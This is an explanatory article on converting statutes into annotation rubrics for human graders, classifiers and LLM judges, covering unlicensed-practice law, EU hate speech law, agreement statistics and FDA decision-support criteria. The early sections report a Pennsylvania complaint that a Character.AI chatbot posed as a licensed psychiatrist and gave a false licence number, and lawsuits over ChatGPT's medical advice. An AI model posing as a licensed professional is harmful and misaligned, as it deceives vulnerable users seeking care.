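# Turning Legal Definitions into Rubrics for Graders and Classifiers

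## How does a legal definition differ from a rubric?

A legal definition is the wording in a statute, regulation or court decision that determines when a legal term applies. A rubric is a written set of questions or criteria, with instructions, that a grader uses to label items such as social media posts or chatbot replies. The grader may be an annotator (a person who labels items), a classifier (a model trained or prompted to assign labels) or an LLM judge (a large language model prompted to grade items against the rubric). Anyone who wants to know how often an AI system gives diagnoses, or how much of a platform's content is criminal hate speech, needs a rubric based on the legal definition. Courts apply a legal definition to one case at a time, after hearing evidence and argument, whereas graders must apply a rubric to thousands of items, usually from their text alone.

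An investigator for Pennsylvania's Department of State tested Character.AI, a service where users talk to customisable chatbot characters. He picked a character named "Emilie", whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry", and wrote that he had been feeling sad, empty, tired all the time and unmotivated. According to the department's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the chatbot mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. Does this reply count as a diagnosis?

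Whether an offer to assess a man for depression counts as practising medicine depends first on the statute. California's definition, in Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 2038*, covers "any undertaking by any method, device, or procedure whatsoever" to ascertain whether someone has a physical or mental disorder, paid or unpaid. The offer is at least close to that. Under the Texas statute, reproduced by FindLaw, diagnosing a disease is practising medicine only if the person publicly professes to be a physician or surgeon, or charges for it directly or indirectly. The same offer from a free chatbot that claimed no title would make a weaker case there. In the Pennsylvania petition, the Department objects that the chatbot posed as a licensed doctor and gave an invalid Pennsylvania licence number, not that it diagnosed anyone, so an annotator who saw only the sentence about depression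 would miss the conduct at issue.

Whether an act counts as a diagnosis can also depend on who performs it. New York has a separate definition of "diagnosing" for nurses, which the New York State Senate's *Section 6901 Definitions* (2014) describes as "distinct from a medical diagnosis". In California, the Attorney General's office advised that unlicensed counsellors could not help a woman take a nonprescription urine test and tell her the result, because reading it for her was a diagnosis (Deukmejian and Johnson, 1979, *Assistance with Nonprescription Pregnancy Testing*). They considered a woman who read the same test alone at home to be making a diagnosis too, but one that the licensing law exempted. A counsellor who only explained how such tests work was not making a diagnosis.

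Medical-device law also considers purpose, in this case the use the maker intends for a product. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* describes the company's health product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Under the analysis in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, one function intended for diagnosis could be enough to bring the product under the authority of the FDA, the US regulator. A grader can't determine whether the product falls under that authority from a single reply.

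### Elements and open texture

Lawyers call the conditions that must all hold the elements of a definition. California's offence of unlicensed practice, in Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 2052*, has several branches, and the one on diagnosis has roughly four elements: someone diagnoses; what they diagnose is an ailment, injury or other physical or mental condition; the condition is that of "any person"; and the person diagnosing has no valid certificate or other legal authority. The Texas definition has a further element, the profession or the fee. If any element is missing, the definition is not met. A grader can usually identify the condition from the reply, but checking for a licence requires a public register. Splitting a definition into simpler questions and combining the answers by a fixed rule is called decomposition.

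Listing a definition's elements does not make each of them precise. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart borrowed the phrase "open texture" from Friedrich Waismann to describe how general terms have clear cases and doubtful ones. In California, taking someone's blood pressure is clearly diagnosis and measuring height with a machine clearly is not, because the legislature included the first in the definition and excluded the second. The pregnancy test was a doubtful case. California's courts had defined diagnosis as recognising a disease from its symptoms, and they had also held that pregnancy is not a disease. Deukmejian and Johnson relied on analogy. They read the statutory definition as "inclusive rather than comprehensive", and a chemical test for a physical condition seemed enough like the listed examples, though another lawyer might have weighed the analogy differently.

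Legislators can leave doubtful cases in a legal definition open until someone has a reason to argue about one. An annotator using a rubric has to answer yes or no for each test result, so whoever writes the rubric must either decide the doubtful cases in advance or leave each annotator to decide them alone.

### Why courts supply so few labels

Courts have ruled on too few chatbot replies for their rulings to serve as reference labels, the labels that count as correct when someone scores annotators or models. OpenAI says over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, but there are only a few lawsuits over its answers. In July 2026 a Florida man sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking treatment before a pulmonary embolism and had crossed from giving information into practising medicine without a licence, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical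 advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* called it the first case of its kind and reported OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and no substitute for diagnosis. By October a Washington man had also sued, relying on California law, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026).

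These disputes are an unusual sample of the replies that people get. In two of the three, someone says he was seriously harmed, and in the third an official sought out the reply. A judgment also decides a claim, which may not settle how an annotator should label a particular sentence. If Pennsylvania wins its injunction because of the false licence, we still won't know whether mentioning depression was a diagnosis. Waiting for more cases doesn't help much either. California passed its first medical practice act in 1876, and a century later Deukmejian and Johnson could find no case on the legality of self-diagnosis.

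Reference labels come from experts, often lawyers or law students, who predict what a court would decide. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. thought that law simply was a prediction of what courts will do. Even if law is more than that, these labels are predictions, so they can be wrong, and two competent people can predict differently.

### From statute to label

Four steps usually separate a statute from a machine's label, and each can lose part of the legal definition. First, officials issue guidance on the statute. Someone then turns the statute and the guidance into an annotation guideline, which is the rubric together with its examples and instructions. Next, annotators apply the guideline to items. Finally, a developer either trains a classifier on their labels or gives the guideline to an LLM judge and uses the human labels to check it.

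Officials tend to answer only the question in front of them. Deukmejian and Johnson fitted home testing under an exemption for the "domestic administration of family remedies", but expressly declined to examine where the domestic setting ends, so their guidance doesn't help an annotator judge a reply about a flatmate's test. They also went beyond the statute, which doesn't say that any chemical test for a physical condition is a diagnosis. A court could reject that proposition. And if the legislature amends the statute but the guidance isn't updated, anyone relying on the guidance will apply the old law, which is one form of drift.

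*Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (Koref, Held and colleagues, 2025) shows how a legal concept becomes a guideline. The project set out to label Czech court decisions as formalistic or not. Formalism, roughly, means deciding by the wording of rules and leaving purpose, fairness and consequences aside. It is a scholars' concept rather than a statutory term, but turning it into labels takes the same work. The team reduced it to five tenets, then drew up eight types of argument that an annotator could look for in a paragraph, most of them with trigger phrases, typical examples and borderline ones. The argument types missed two of the tenets, dismissing cases on formal grounds and giving scant reasons, because counting arguments cannot detect them. In pilot work, annotators judged some decisions full of formalistic arguments to be non-formalistic as a whole, because a single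 decisive appeal to principle could outweigh many routine citations. The team therefore added a separate label for the whole decision.

Even with a good guideline, it can be hard to decide whether a concept applies to a particular text. In *Modeling Legal Reasoning*, Thalken and colleagues (2023) had upper-year law students label paragraphs by mode of legal reasoning. The modes were clear enough in the abstract, but it was difficult to decide which one a paragraph belonged to when the evidence in it was incomplete. When annotators disagree, someone has to choose the label. In the Czech project, a more senior lawyer did this, which gives a model a single label to learn from but hides that the case was doubtful. Koref and colleagues also published every annotator's original labels, so later users can see which cases were doubtful.

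A classifier then learns to reproduce the labels, including any mistakes in them. The best Czech model for whole decisions reached 83.8% on a balanced F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms. This score measures how closely the model matched the labels the senior lawyer approved, including any errors made earlier in the process. An LLM judge that works directly from the guideline avoids some of these errors, but where the guideline doesn't cover a case, it may use the everyday meaning of "diagnosis", which is not a definition set by law.

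### Reliability and validity

A label is unreliable if another grading of the same item gives a different result, and invalid if it does not measure the legal concept it is meant to measure. The concepts of reliability and validity come from the quantitative social sciences, where researchers use things they can observe to study things they can't observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. Jacobs and Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) applied these concepts to computational systems, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) extends them to LLM judges.

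A rubric can be reliable without matching the legal definition. Suppose a rubric for diagnosis consists of one question: does the reply contain the name of a disease? Annotators will rarely disagree, and a competent LLM judge will give nearly the same answers every time. But consider two replies. In one, a chatbot explains to a student what diabetes is. In the other, a chatbot tells a user who uploaded a photograph of her urine test that the dark ring means she is pregnant. Because the rubric measures only medical vocabulary, everyone flags the first reply and clears the second. On Deukmejian and Johnson's reading of California law, both labels are wrong, since interpreting one woman's test for her is diagnosis and general instruction is not. (Whether a chatbot or its maker can be the unlicensed "person" is a separate element.)

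The question lacks content validity because it leaves out relevant parts of the concept, most importantly that somebody reaches a conclusion about a particular person. It also has poor discriminant validity because its results vary with something other than diagnosis. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* takes both terms from Jacobs and Wallach.

Ordinary annotation practice guards against unreliability much better than it guards against departures from the legal definition. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), written for Chinese judicial decisions, sensibly recommends training the annotators, running a pilot, finding the labels they disagree on most, and revising the guideline until disagreement falls within an acceptable range. But because the process stops once annotators agree enough, a team that disagreed about urine tests could finish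 by adopting the disease-name question.

### Measuring agreement

The usual gauge of reliability is inter-annotator agreement, or how often annotators give the same label. A raw percentage overstates it, because two people who labelled at random would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. For example, Ana and Ben each label the same 100 chatbot replies as diagnosis or not. Both say yes to 40 and both say no to 45. Ana alone says yes to 10, and Ben alone to 5. Their observed agreement is 85 out of 100, or 0.85. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each kept their own rate of yeses (Ana 50%, Ben 45%) but assigned them at random. They would both say yes 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225 of the time and both say no 0.50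 × 0.55 = 0.275 of the time, for a total of 0.50. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

The first row below holds that example. In the other two, diagnoses are rare.

| Replies | Both yes | Only Ana yes | Only Ben yes | Both no | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common label | 40 | 10 | 5 | 45 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Rare label | 1 | 3 | 2 | 94 | 0.95 | 0.932 | 0.26 |
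| Rare label, no shared yes | 0 | 3 | 2 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.951 | −0.02 |

In the second row, Ana says yes to 4 replies and Ben to 3, so chance agreement is 0.04 × 0.03 + 0.96 × 0.97 = 0.932, and kappa is 0.018 / 0.068, or about 0.26. They agree on 95% of the replies, but on only one of the six that at least one of them flagged. If both had said no to that one, raw agreement would still be 95%, but kappa would be below zero. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a scenario with the same pattern, high observed agreement and a negative kappa, in its comparison of agreement measures.

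Statisticians disagree about whether the low kappa is fair. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* objects that annotators may say no to most items because they correctly see that most are noes, yet the formula counts this agreement as chance. It also objects that the formula's model of chance assumes annotators guess all the time, which real annotators do not. Kappa can also change a lot with a single item when yeses are rare. If Ana and Ben had shared two yeses instead of one, with the same five disagreements, their kappa would have been 0.42. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* recommends checking kappa for each category separately. A legal rubric is usually meant to find the rare yes, so the low kappa deserves more weight than the 95% agreement, though it is best to print the whole table.

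Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of annotators, missing labels and graded scales by comparing observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. As a rule of thumb, Krippendorff considers 0.800 sufficient and values from 0.667 up to that enough only for tentative conclusions. Thalken and colleagues' law students reached 0.63. The Czech project used a variant of alpha for the argument types. Agreement in the two parts of its data was 0.95 and 0.94 on arguments from case law, but 0.20 and 0.21 on arguments from practical consequences.

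That gap more likely comes from how visible the arguments are than from how rare they are. A citation to a judgment or a commentary is on the page, whereas an annotator has to infer that a judge is reasoning from consequences. Arguments from legal doctrine appeared in only 68 of 9,183 paragraphs, half as many as arguments from consequences, yet agreement on them was 0.90 or better. Koref and colleagues tried repeated revisions, better definitions, more examples and flowcharts on their weakest categories, but gained little. They attributed the problem to the concepts rather than the guidelines, because they found good reasons for either label in most of the disagreements.

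## How is a statute broken into questions that annotators can answer?

The Czech team kept asking annotators about the difficult concept and tried to word the question better. A team can instead break the concept into simpler questions (decomposition) and ask annotators only those, so that they never have to decide whether a post is criminal. Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2022) did this for EU hate speech law in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*. They wanted to use annotators without legal training to label German social media posts as punishable or not, and they knew of nobody else who had broken a hate speech law into annotation questions.

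### From Article 1 to a decision tree

The law in question is the Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008). It obliges each member state to make certain conduct punishable in its own criminal law, but doesn't criminalize that conduct directly. Germany's version is § 130 of its Criminal Code, on incitement to hatred. Article 1(1)(a) of the framework decision protects groups that are defined by one of six grounds: religion, race, colour, descent, ethnic origin and national origin. It describes the conduct as intentionally and "publicly inciting to violence or hatred" against such a group or one of its members. Article 1(1)(b) extends this to distributing texts and pictures.

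Any public social media post meets the requirements of being public and distributing material, so Zufall and colleagues merged points (a) and (b) and did not ask annotators about either requirement. The remaining questions were whether the post addresses a protected group (the target group) and whether it incites hatred or violence against that group (the targeting conduct). They left out points (c) and (d) of the same article, which cover publicly condoning, denying or grossly trivialising genocide and other international crimes. A post denying the Holocaust could therefore be labelled not punishable under their scheme even if it falls under point (d).

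For the target group, an annotator first decides whether the post is about a group, or about one person as a member of a group, and then whether any of the listed grounds defines that group. Zufall and colleagues settled several doubtful cases in advance. People of Jewish descent count even if they no longer share the faith, because a recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) gives "descent" that meaning. "Foreigners" and "refugees" on their own do not count, because the team considered the words too general to refer to a nationality or ethnic group. German law also protects "sections of the population", which covers refugees.

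The targeting conduct was harder, because the Framework Decision doesn't define "inciting". A recital limits "hatred" to hatred on the listed grounds, but national courts decide the rest. Zufall and colleagues took their definitions from German case law, where the meaning of these terms has long been stable. Inciting is "conduct influencing emotions and intellect of others" that is clearly intended to influence them and goes beyond rejection, contempt or mere endorsement. To incite hatred, a statement must be "objectively capable and subjectively intended" to create or strengthen a heightened hostile attitude towards the group. To incite violence, it must move others to decide to use violence, which includes violent expulsion and pogroms as well as assault.

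The result is a decision tree, which is equivalent to one formula:

punishable = (group OR member of a group) AND (race OR colour OR religion OR descent OR national origin OR ethnic origin) AND (incites hatred OR incites violence)

The rubric thus combines an EU list of groups with a German understanding of the conduct. That is a reasonable way to fill the gap, but it limits where the labels are valid. If courts in another member state set a lower threshold for hatred, annotators using this tree will miss posts that are criminal there.

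### Running posts through the tree

One post in the dataset complains that too few synagogues are on fire. It doesn't name any people, but the mention of synagogues implies Jews, so the annotators recorded that the post refers to a group of persons and that the group is protected. They marked the post as inciting violence but not hatred. The post is punishable because one kind of conduct is enough.

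Another post insults left-wingers and calls for all of them to be shot. The post incites violence against a group of persons, but politics is not among the listed grounds, so the formula gives "not punishable" (the post may well break some other law). An annotator asked whether this was hate speech would probably have said yes. With the tree, the list of grounds determines the result, and the annotator's own sense of how bad the post is has less influence.

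The tree can also flag too much. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) discusses a post that uses a slang word for ethnic Germans, calls them a subhuman race and says they deserve to be wiped out. The post is punishable under the formula above because Germans are a national group and the post calls for violence. Von Cossel's tree for § 130(1) has a further branch, because the German offence covers only statements "suited to causing a disturbance of the public peace". In von Cossel's view, the post does not meet this condition because a demographic majority faces no realistic threat of exclusion. Article 1(2) of the Framework Decision lets member states add such a condition. Zufall and colleagues left these conditions out of the questions because only a few states use them, but one of those states is Germany, whose prosecutors supplied their expert labels.

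In *Hate Speech Criteria*, Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022) ask rubric writers to make five choices explicitly: which groups count, whether a majority can be a target, whether it matters who is speaking, what kind of reference links the abuse to the group, and what effect the words are liable to have. Within each choice, they mark some options as standard, such as incitement to violence, and others as optional, such as insulting a group, which Dutch law recognises. They coded Zufall and colleagues as specifying the groups and the effects and leaving the other three choices open.

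Such modules are useful because a team can replace one and keep the others. Language, for instance, is a protected ground in Belgium but not in the Netherlands, so a Belgian rubric needs a longer list of groups. Khurana and colleagues note that a module labelled "violence" doesn't specify how severe a call for violence must be. Telling people to throw tomatoes at a group and telling them to gun the group down are both calls for violence, so someone still has to set a threshold and illustrate it with examples.

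### Did the laypeople annotate consistently?

Before building a dataset, Zufall and colleagues ran a feasibility study on 156 posts. They invented the posts because the public prosecutors who took part would have had to open an investigation into every real post they found punishable. The prosecutors used their training to judge the posts under § 130, without the tree. One group of laypeople read the text of § 130 and decided directly whether each post was punishable. Another group followed the annotation scheme, and the team used their answers to derive whether each post was punishable.

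The paper shows the results only in a chart, but *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?* (Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall, 2025) gives figures for 150 of the posts. Kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was 0.79 for the three prosecutors, 0.48 for the two laypeople with the scheme, and 0.31 for the three with only the statute. The scheme closed about a third of the gap between laypeople and prosecutors. It's hard to say how much of this came from splitting the question, because the scheme also included plain-language definitions from case law. Each group also had only two or three people, so one careful annotator could account for much of the difference.

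The team then adapted the scheme from § 130 to the EU text and had two paid laypeople annotate 1,000 German-language posts. A lawyer labelled 101 of the posts with the same scheme.

| Source of posts | Posts | Punishable |
|---|---|---|
| Invented by volunteers | 157 | 13.5% |
| Found by web search, from court decisions | 80 | 6.2% |
| Collected by an anti-hate-speech initiative | 88 | 10.2% |
| Tweets already labelled as abuse or insult | 425 | 0.9% |
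| Other tweets on the same topics | 250 | 0.0% |

Of the 425 tweets that an earlier project had labelled as abuse or insult, about four were punishable as incitement. A perfect classifier for abusive language would misclassify about 99% of those tweets if someone used it to find criminal incitement. This figure applies only to this offence and this list of groups. Foreigners and migrants were the most common target in the dataset, and the EU text doesn't protect them as such, so the share of punishable tweets could be higher under German law. Some of the tweets might also be punishable as insults, a separate offence in Germany.

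The low share for posts from court decisions is more surprising. The team had searched for hateful posts that courts had dealt with, yet about 75 of the 80 didn't meet the scheme's definition. This doesn't prove the scheme wrong, since the courts may have acquitted, applied a different offence or relied on the broader German list of groups. Comparing the labels with the judgments, post by post, would have helped test the scheme's validity.

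These are the kappas for the full dataset:

| Label | The two laypeople | First layperson and lawyer | Second layperson and lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any target group | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Inciting hatred | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Inciting violence | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Any targeting conduct | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Punishable | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

The agreement figures in Zufall and colleagues' table are too low to support their conclusion that with simpler sub-decisions "even laypersons can annotate consistently". Kappa is moderate for the two aggregated parts, target group and targeting conduct, ranging from 0.52 to 0.70. For "punishable", the label that matters legally, it ranges from 0.33 to 0.43, far below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667.

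Their explanation that people agree on the facts (the group and the conduct) but disagree on the interpretation can't be quite right, because the scheme has no separate step for interpretation. The "punishable" label follows mechanically from the group and conduct answers, so any disagreement about the label must come from those answers.

A rough calculation shows that the combining rule could produce most of the drop. Suppose two annotators each find a protected group in 26% of posts and inciting conduct in 13%, which is close to the rates in the dataset, and their kappas are 0.53 and 0.56, as in the table. They then both find a group in about 17% of posts and both find inciting conduct in about 8%. If the answers about conduct are independent of the answers about groups, both annotators arrive at "punishable" for 0.17 × 0.08, or about 1.4% of posts. Each alone arrives at it for 0.26 × 0.13,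 or 3.4%, and by chance they would coincide on 0.1%. When two annotators have the same rate of yeses, kappa simplifies to

κ = (both say yes − both say yes by chance) / (one says yes − both say yes by chance)

which is (1.36 − 0.11) / (3.38 − 0.11), or about 0.38. The actual figure was 0.33. So moderate agreement on two parts turns into poor agreement on the whole, without any further dispute about the law.

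Agreement on "inciting hatred" is the lowest in the table, partly because such cases are rare. In an earlier version of the paper, Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2020) count only 14 among 1,006 final annotations, so the lawyer's 101 posts may have contained just one or two, too few for a stable kappa. "Inciting hatred" is also the question in the tree that leaves the most to interpretation, because an annotator has to decide whether a post goes beyond contempt and is meant to intensify hostility. Splitting Article 1 into parts didn't make that decision easier, but it showed where the difficulty was, which a single yes-or-no question about whether a post is punishable would have hidden.

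### What a classifier gained from the parts

Zufall and colleagues also trained classifiers on the labels after a legal expert had settled the disagreements. They used BERT, a language model from before the era of chatbots, so the scores are only of historical interest. A model trained directly on the "punishable" label reached an F1 score of 0.39. Separate models for each question, combined using the decision tree, reached 0.42.

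The scores understate the difference between the two results. Of the 40 punishable cases in the dataset, the direct model found about 11 and raised about 5 false alarms. The models for the parts found about 17 and raised about 25 false alarms. Which is better depends on whether a human reviews what the classifier flags. With only 40 punishable cases, neither result is precise.

The element models found more cases than the direct model, even though a post had to pass every stage, probably because of the number of training examples. The direct model had 40 punishable posts to learn from, whereas 262 annotations marked a protected group and 120 marked incitement to violence. Elements are often more common than the offence they make up, and a model (or a trainee annotator) can learn them from posts that aren't criminal. This advantage disappeared when an element was itself rare. The model for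 inciting hatred had 14 examples and scored 0.11.

The direct model mostly made mistakes about the target. It flagged a post that repeated the word "deport" without mentioning anyone, and another that called for gay men to be castrated and locked up, although sexual orientation is not on the EU list. It missed a football chant about building a metro line from Jerusalem to Auschwitz. With separate questions, a developer can see which element a model got wrong and collect more examples of that element.

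### Judging facts and judging rules

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that people give different answers about the elements when they know what the answers are for. This is the main objection to decomposition, because everything so far assumes that the answers would be the same.

The team invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for forum comments. Each code listed three features, and having any one of them was a violation. A meal broke the policy if it was high in sugar, contained a significant amount of fried food, or had less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables. A dog broke the pet code if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. Annotators did not need specialist knowledge to identify these features, and they did not have to judge anyone's intent.

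Each code had 2,000 photographs or comments. Twenty people labelled each item in a descriptive condition and twenty others in a normative condition, so each condition produced 40,000 sets of answers per code. In the descriptive condition, people said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers then applied the rule themselves, counting an item as a violation if any feature was marked present. In the normative condition, people read the rule, said whether the item violated it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer. Logically, the two procedures should give the same result.

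Instead, the descriptive answers implied more violations under all four codes. On average, the share of people whose answers amounted to "violation" was less than 8 percentage points higher for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points higher for meals and pets. The two conditions gave significantly different results for 3.5% of the comments but 37.8% of the meals. The difference was significant for 63% of the meals that people found hard to agree on, which are also the hardest cases for a rubric to settle.

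Descriptive labels differed significantly from rule judgments under all four codes even when people knew the setting. Balagopalan and colleagues tested this because "high skin exposure" can mean one thing for an office and another for a night out. They added a condition in which people still labelled only features but were told, for example, that the clothes were for an office or school, or that meals should be "healthy and wholesome". For meals and pets, knowing the setting made no significant difference on average. For comments, it increased the share of items with a significant gap from about 4% to 10%.

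Models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate at predicting people's rule judgments than models trained on normative labels, and they falsely reported violations more often. The loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. For comments, switching from descriptive to normative labels improved a small model by 5.5%, while keeping the descriptive labels and switching to a larger model gained only 2.1%.

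The reason people differ in this way is less certain. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when judging violations because a wrong finding may harm somebody, whereas a wrong answer about a fact only misdescribes the world. Balagopalan says in an MIT news article, Zewe's *Study*, that the team didn't test the reason and would like to repeat the experiment with experts such as doctors or lawyers. The participants in this one were all crowd workers from the United States or Canada.

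This result is not directly comparable with that of the feasibility study, where laypeople with separate questions did better than laypeople who judged the rule directly, because the two studies used different standards of correctness. Zufall and colleagues compared both groups' judgments with those of prosecutors. Balagopalan and colleagues treated ordinary people's direct judgment as the correct answer and measured how far the assembled labels departed from it. That standard is reasonable for a building's pet code, since the residents' view of "aggressive" is arguably what the code means. It is much less reasonable for § 130, because a layperson's direct judgment of what is criminal can be wrong in law.

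German lawyers learn to apply a statute element by element, so a tree of questions resembles what the prosecutors were trained to do. American juries, as Balagopalan and colleagues point out, usually give a verdict of guilty or not guilty without first reporting their findings of fact. Their objection therefore applies more strongly to a rubric meant to predict a jury's verdict from separate factual answers.

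### How the combining rule shapes errors

Some of the extra violations come from how errors combine across questions rather than from annotators' psychology. Suppose each question in a rubric gets a wrong yes 5% of the time when the feature is absent and a correct yes 80% of the time when it's present, and errors on different questions are independent. Under an "any of these" rule with three questions, an item with none of the features is cleared only if all three answers are correct. That happens 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 86% of the time, so the rule wrongly flags 14% of such items. An "all of these" rule with two questions catches only 0.80 × 0.80 = 64% of true violations.

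| Rule | Features really present | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| One question | none | 5% |
| One question | one | 80% |
| Any of three | none | 14% |
| Any of three | one | 82% |
| All of two | none | 0.25% |
| All of two | one | 4% |
| All of two | both | 64% |

An "any" rule therefore accumulates false alarms, and an "all" rule accumulates misses. Both problems grow with the number of elements. California's offence of unlicensed practice has roughly four, and four questions that each catch 80% of violations would together catch 41% under an "all" rule if their errors were independent. Real errors rarely are. If the same ambiguous posts mislead annotators on every question, the false-alarm rate under "any" falls back towards 5%, and the catch rate under "all" rises towards 80%.

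All four of Balagopalan and colleagues' codes used an "any" rule, so some excess of violations was to be expected. The rule can't fully explain the excess, because people in the descriptive condition also marked 11 of the 12 individual features more often than people in the normative condition did. But the rule can enlarge such differences. If knowing the rule lowers the rate of yeses on each of three features from 8% to 5%, a gap of 3 points, the share of items with at least one yes falls from 22% to 14%, a gap of 8 points.

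The statute fixes whether a rubric combines answers with "any" or "all", but the rubric's writer can choose how doubtful answers count. Zufall and colleagues resolve doubts about irony or sarcasm in favour of the post's writer, as a criminal court would. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), on a similar scheme for German defamation offences, argues for the opposite choice in triage, where an undecided step can count as "punishable" if a human will review every flagged post. This offsets some of the misses that accumulate under an "all" rule, but the resulting labels overstate how much content is criminal and so are unsuitable for estimating that amount.

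Developers can also learn the combining rule from labelled data. *xList-Hate* (2026) uses a checklist of yes/no questions based on conditions that recur in legal standards and platform policies, and combines the answers with a trained decision tree. A learned rule may fit the labels better, but it could flag a post with no protected target if that improved the fit, and the output would then no longer follow the legal definition.

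### When decomposition helps

None of the studies of human annotators separates the effect of splitting a question from the effect of supplying definitions, but some tests on language models do. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) tested ten models on four datasets, giving them the same definition of hate speech either as one question or as separate questions whose answers were combined by a fixed AND/OR rule. Splitting significantly improved the results in 20% of the comparisons and worsened them in about 37%. The score of GPT-6 Sol, one of the strongest models in the test, barely changed on three datasets and fell by 5.7 points on the fourth. The largest gain, 35.8 points, was for a small model that had done very badly with the single question. The models were scored against the datasets' own labels, not legal assessments, so a model could in principle have followed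 the definition more closely and scored worse.

Ludwig and colleagues used prosecutors' labels in their test, though the models are now old. Splitting § 130 into stages was no better than pasting in the statute for any of the four models. When the team added case-law definitions to the stages, agreement with the prosecutors rose for all four. Von Cossel, who works for the company behind the method, reports a much bigger benefit from the § 130 tree. With the tree, 80% to 86% of the posts that models flagged were illegal, compared with 34% to 49% without it. But each question in the tree came with selected legal material, which may have helped more than the tree itself.

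These results suggest that telling graders the law helps more than splitting the question. This fits the feasibility study, where the laypeople who did better had also received the definitions. Splitting is still worthwhile when graders don't know the law and the statute consists of conditions they can check separately, such as a closed list of protected groups. It also lets a team see which element caused a disagreement, or replace the list of groups for another country. It helps little with an element like "incites hatred", which is hard to judge even as a single question. It also suits a definition poorly if courts weigh the elements against each other, as they do when they balance public peace against freedom of expression.

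Annotators who answer separate questions should at least know which rule their answers will be used to apply, because Balagopalan and colleagues found that describing the setting alone was not enough. It also costs little to have a few people, preferably lawyers, judge directly whether each item in a sample breaks the rule. If the assembled labels contain many more violations than these direct judgments, the cause may be how the questions were asked rather than what the posts say.

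## How has medical-device law turned "clinical decision" into a test for software?

US medical-device law is already close to a rubric. Congress set four criteria for deciding whether decision-support software is a medical device, and the FDA has published tests for them with dozens of worked examples. A rubric writer can reuse much of this, but the criteria depend on what the maker intends the software to do, and a grader usually sees only what it did.

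Under section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing, mitigating or preventing disease. In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act added section 520(o), which takes some software back out of that definition. The agency explains its reading in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Decision-support software is exempt under section 520(o)(1)(E) if the maker intends it:

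1. not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements from the body;
2. to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines;
3. to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition;
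4. to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software for a clinical decision about an individual patient.

Software must meet all four to be exempt, so the test for a device is an "any" rule:

device = medical purpose AND (fails 1 OR fails 2 OR fails 3 OR fails 4)

With four criteria, a 5% false-alarm rate on each becomes about 19% overall if the errors are independent.

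The guidance is not binding, and a court could read the criteria differently. When the previous version came out in 2022, a critic quoted by MedTech Dive called the FDA's interpretations "far from what Congress provided in its statutory language". A rubric based on the guidance therefore tests software against the FDA's reading of the statute.

### What goes in

Criteria 1 and 2 concern the software's inputs. Medical images include scans and ordinary photographs that the software analyses for a medical purpose. A pattern means repeated measurements. A single laboratory blood glucose result is medical information under criterion 2, but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern, so software that analyses them fails criterion 1.

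The FDA acknowledges a continuum between single and continuous measurements but doesn't give a number at which separate results become a pattern. In its examples, software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings fails criterion 1, while software that uses daily heart rate and blood pressure readings fails only on other criteria. A rubric would need a cut-off between hourly and daily readings.

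### Options or a directive

Patient-facing software fails criterion 3 because the statute exempts only recommendations to a health care professional, which the FDA takes to mean someone licensed, registered or certified to provide care. One of its examples is software that helps people with diabetes calculate their insulin dose. Cautious wording or a list of options would not rescue it. For a chatbot that its maker intends to give patients recommendations about diagnosis or treatment, there is thus no need to grade individual replies under this criterion. (Being a device doesn't always mean facing enforcement. The FDA has other policies under which it leaves some software functions alone.)

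Software meant for professionals meets criterion 3 if it provides a list of treatment options, ranked or unranked, or a list of possible next steps, but not if it provides a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive." For example, software that gives a doctor a ranked list of treatments for a patient's irregular heartbeat meets the criterion, but software that analyses a patient's record and sounds an alarm for sepsis does not.

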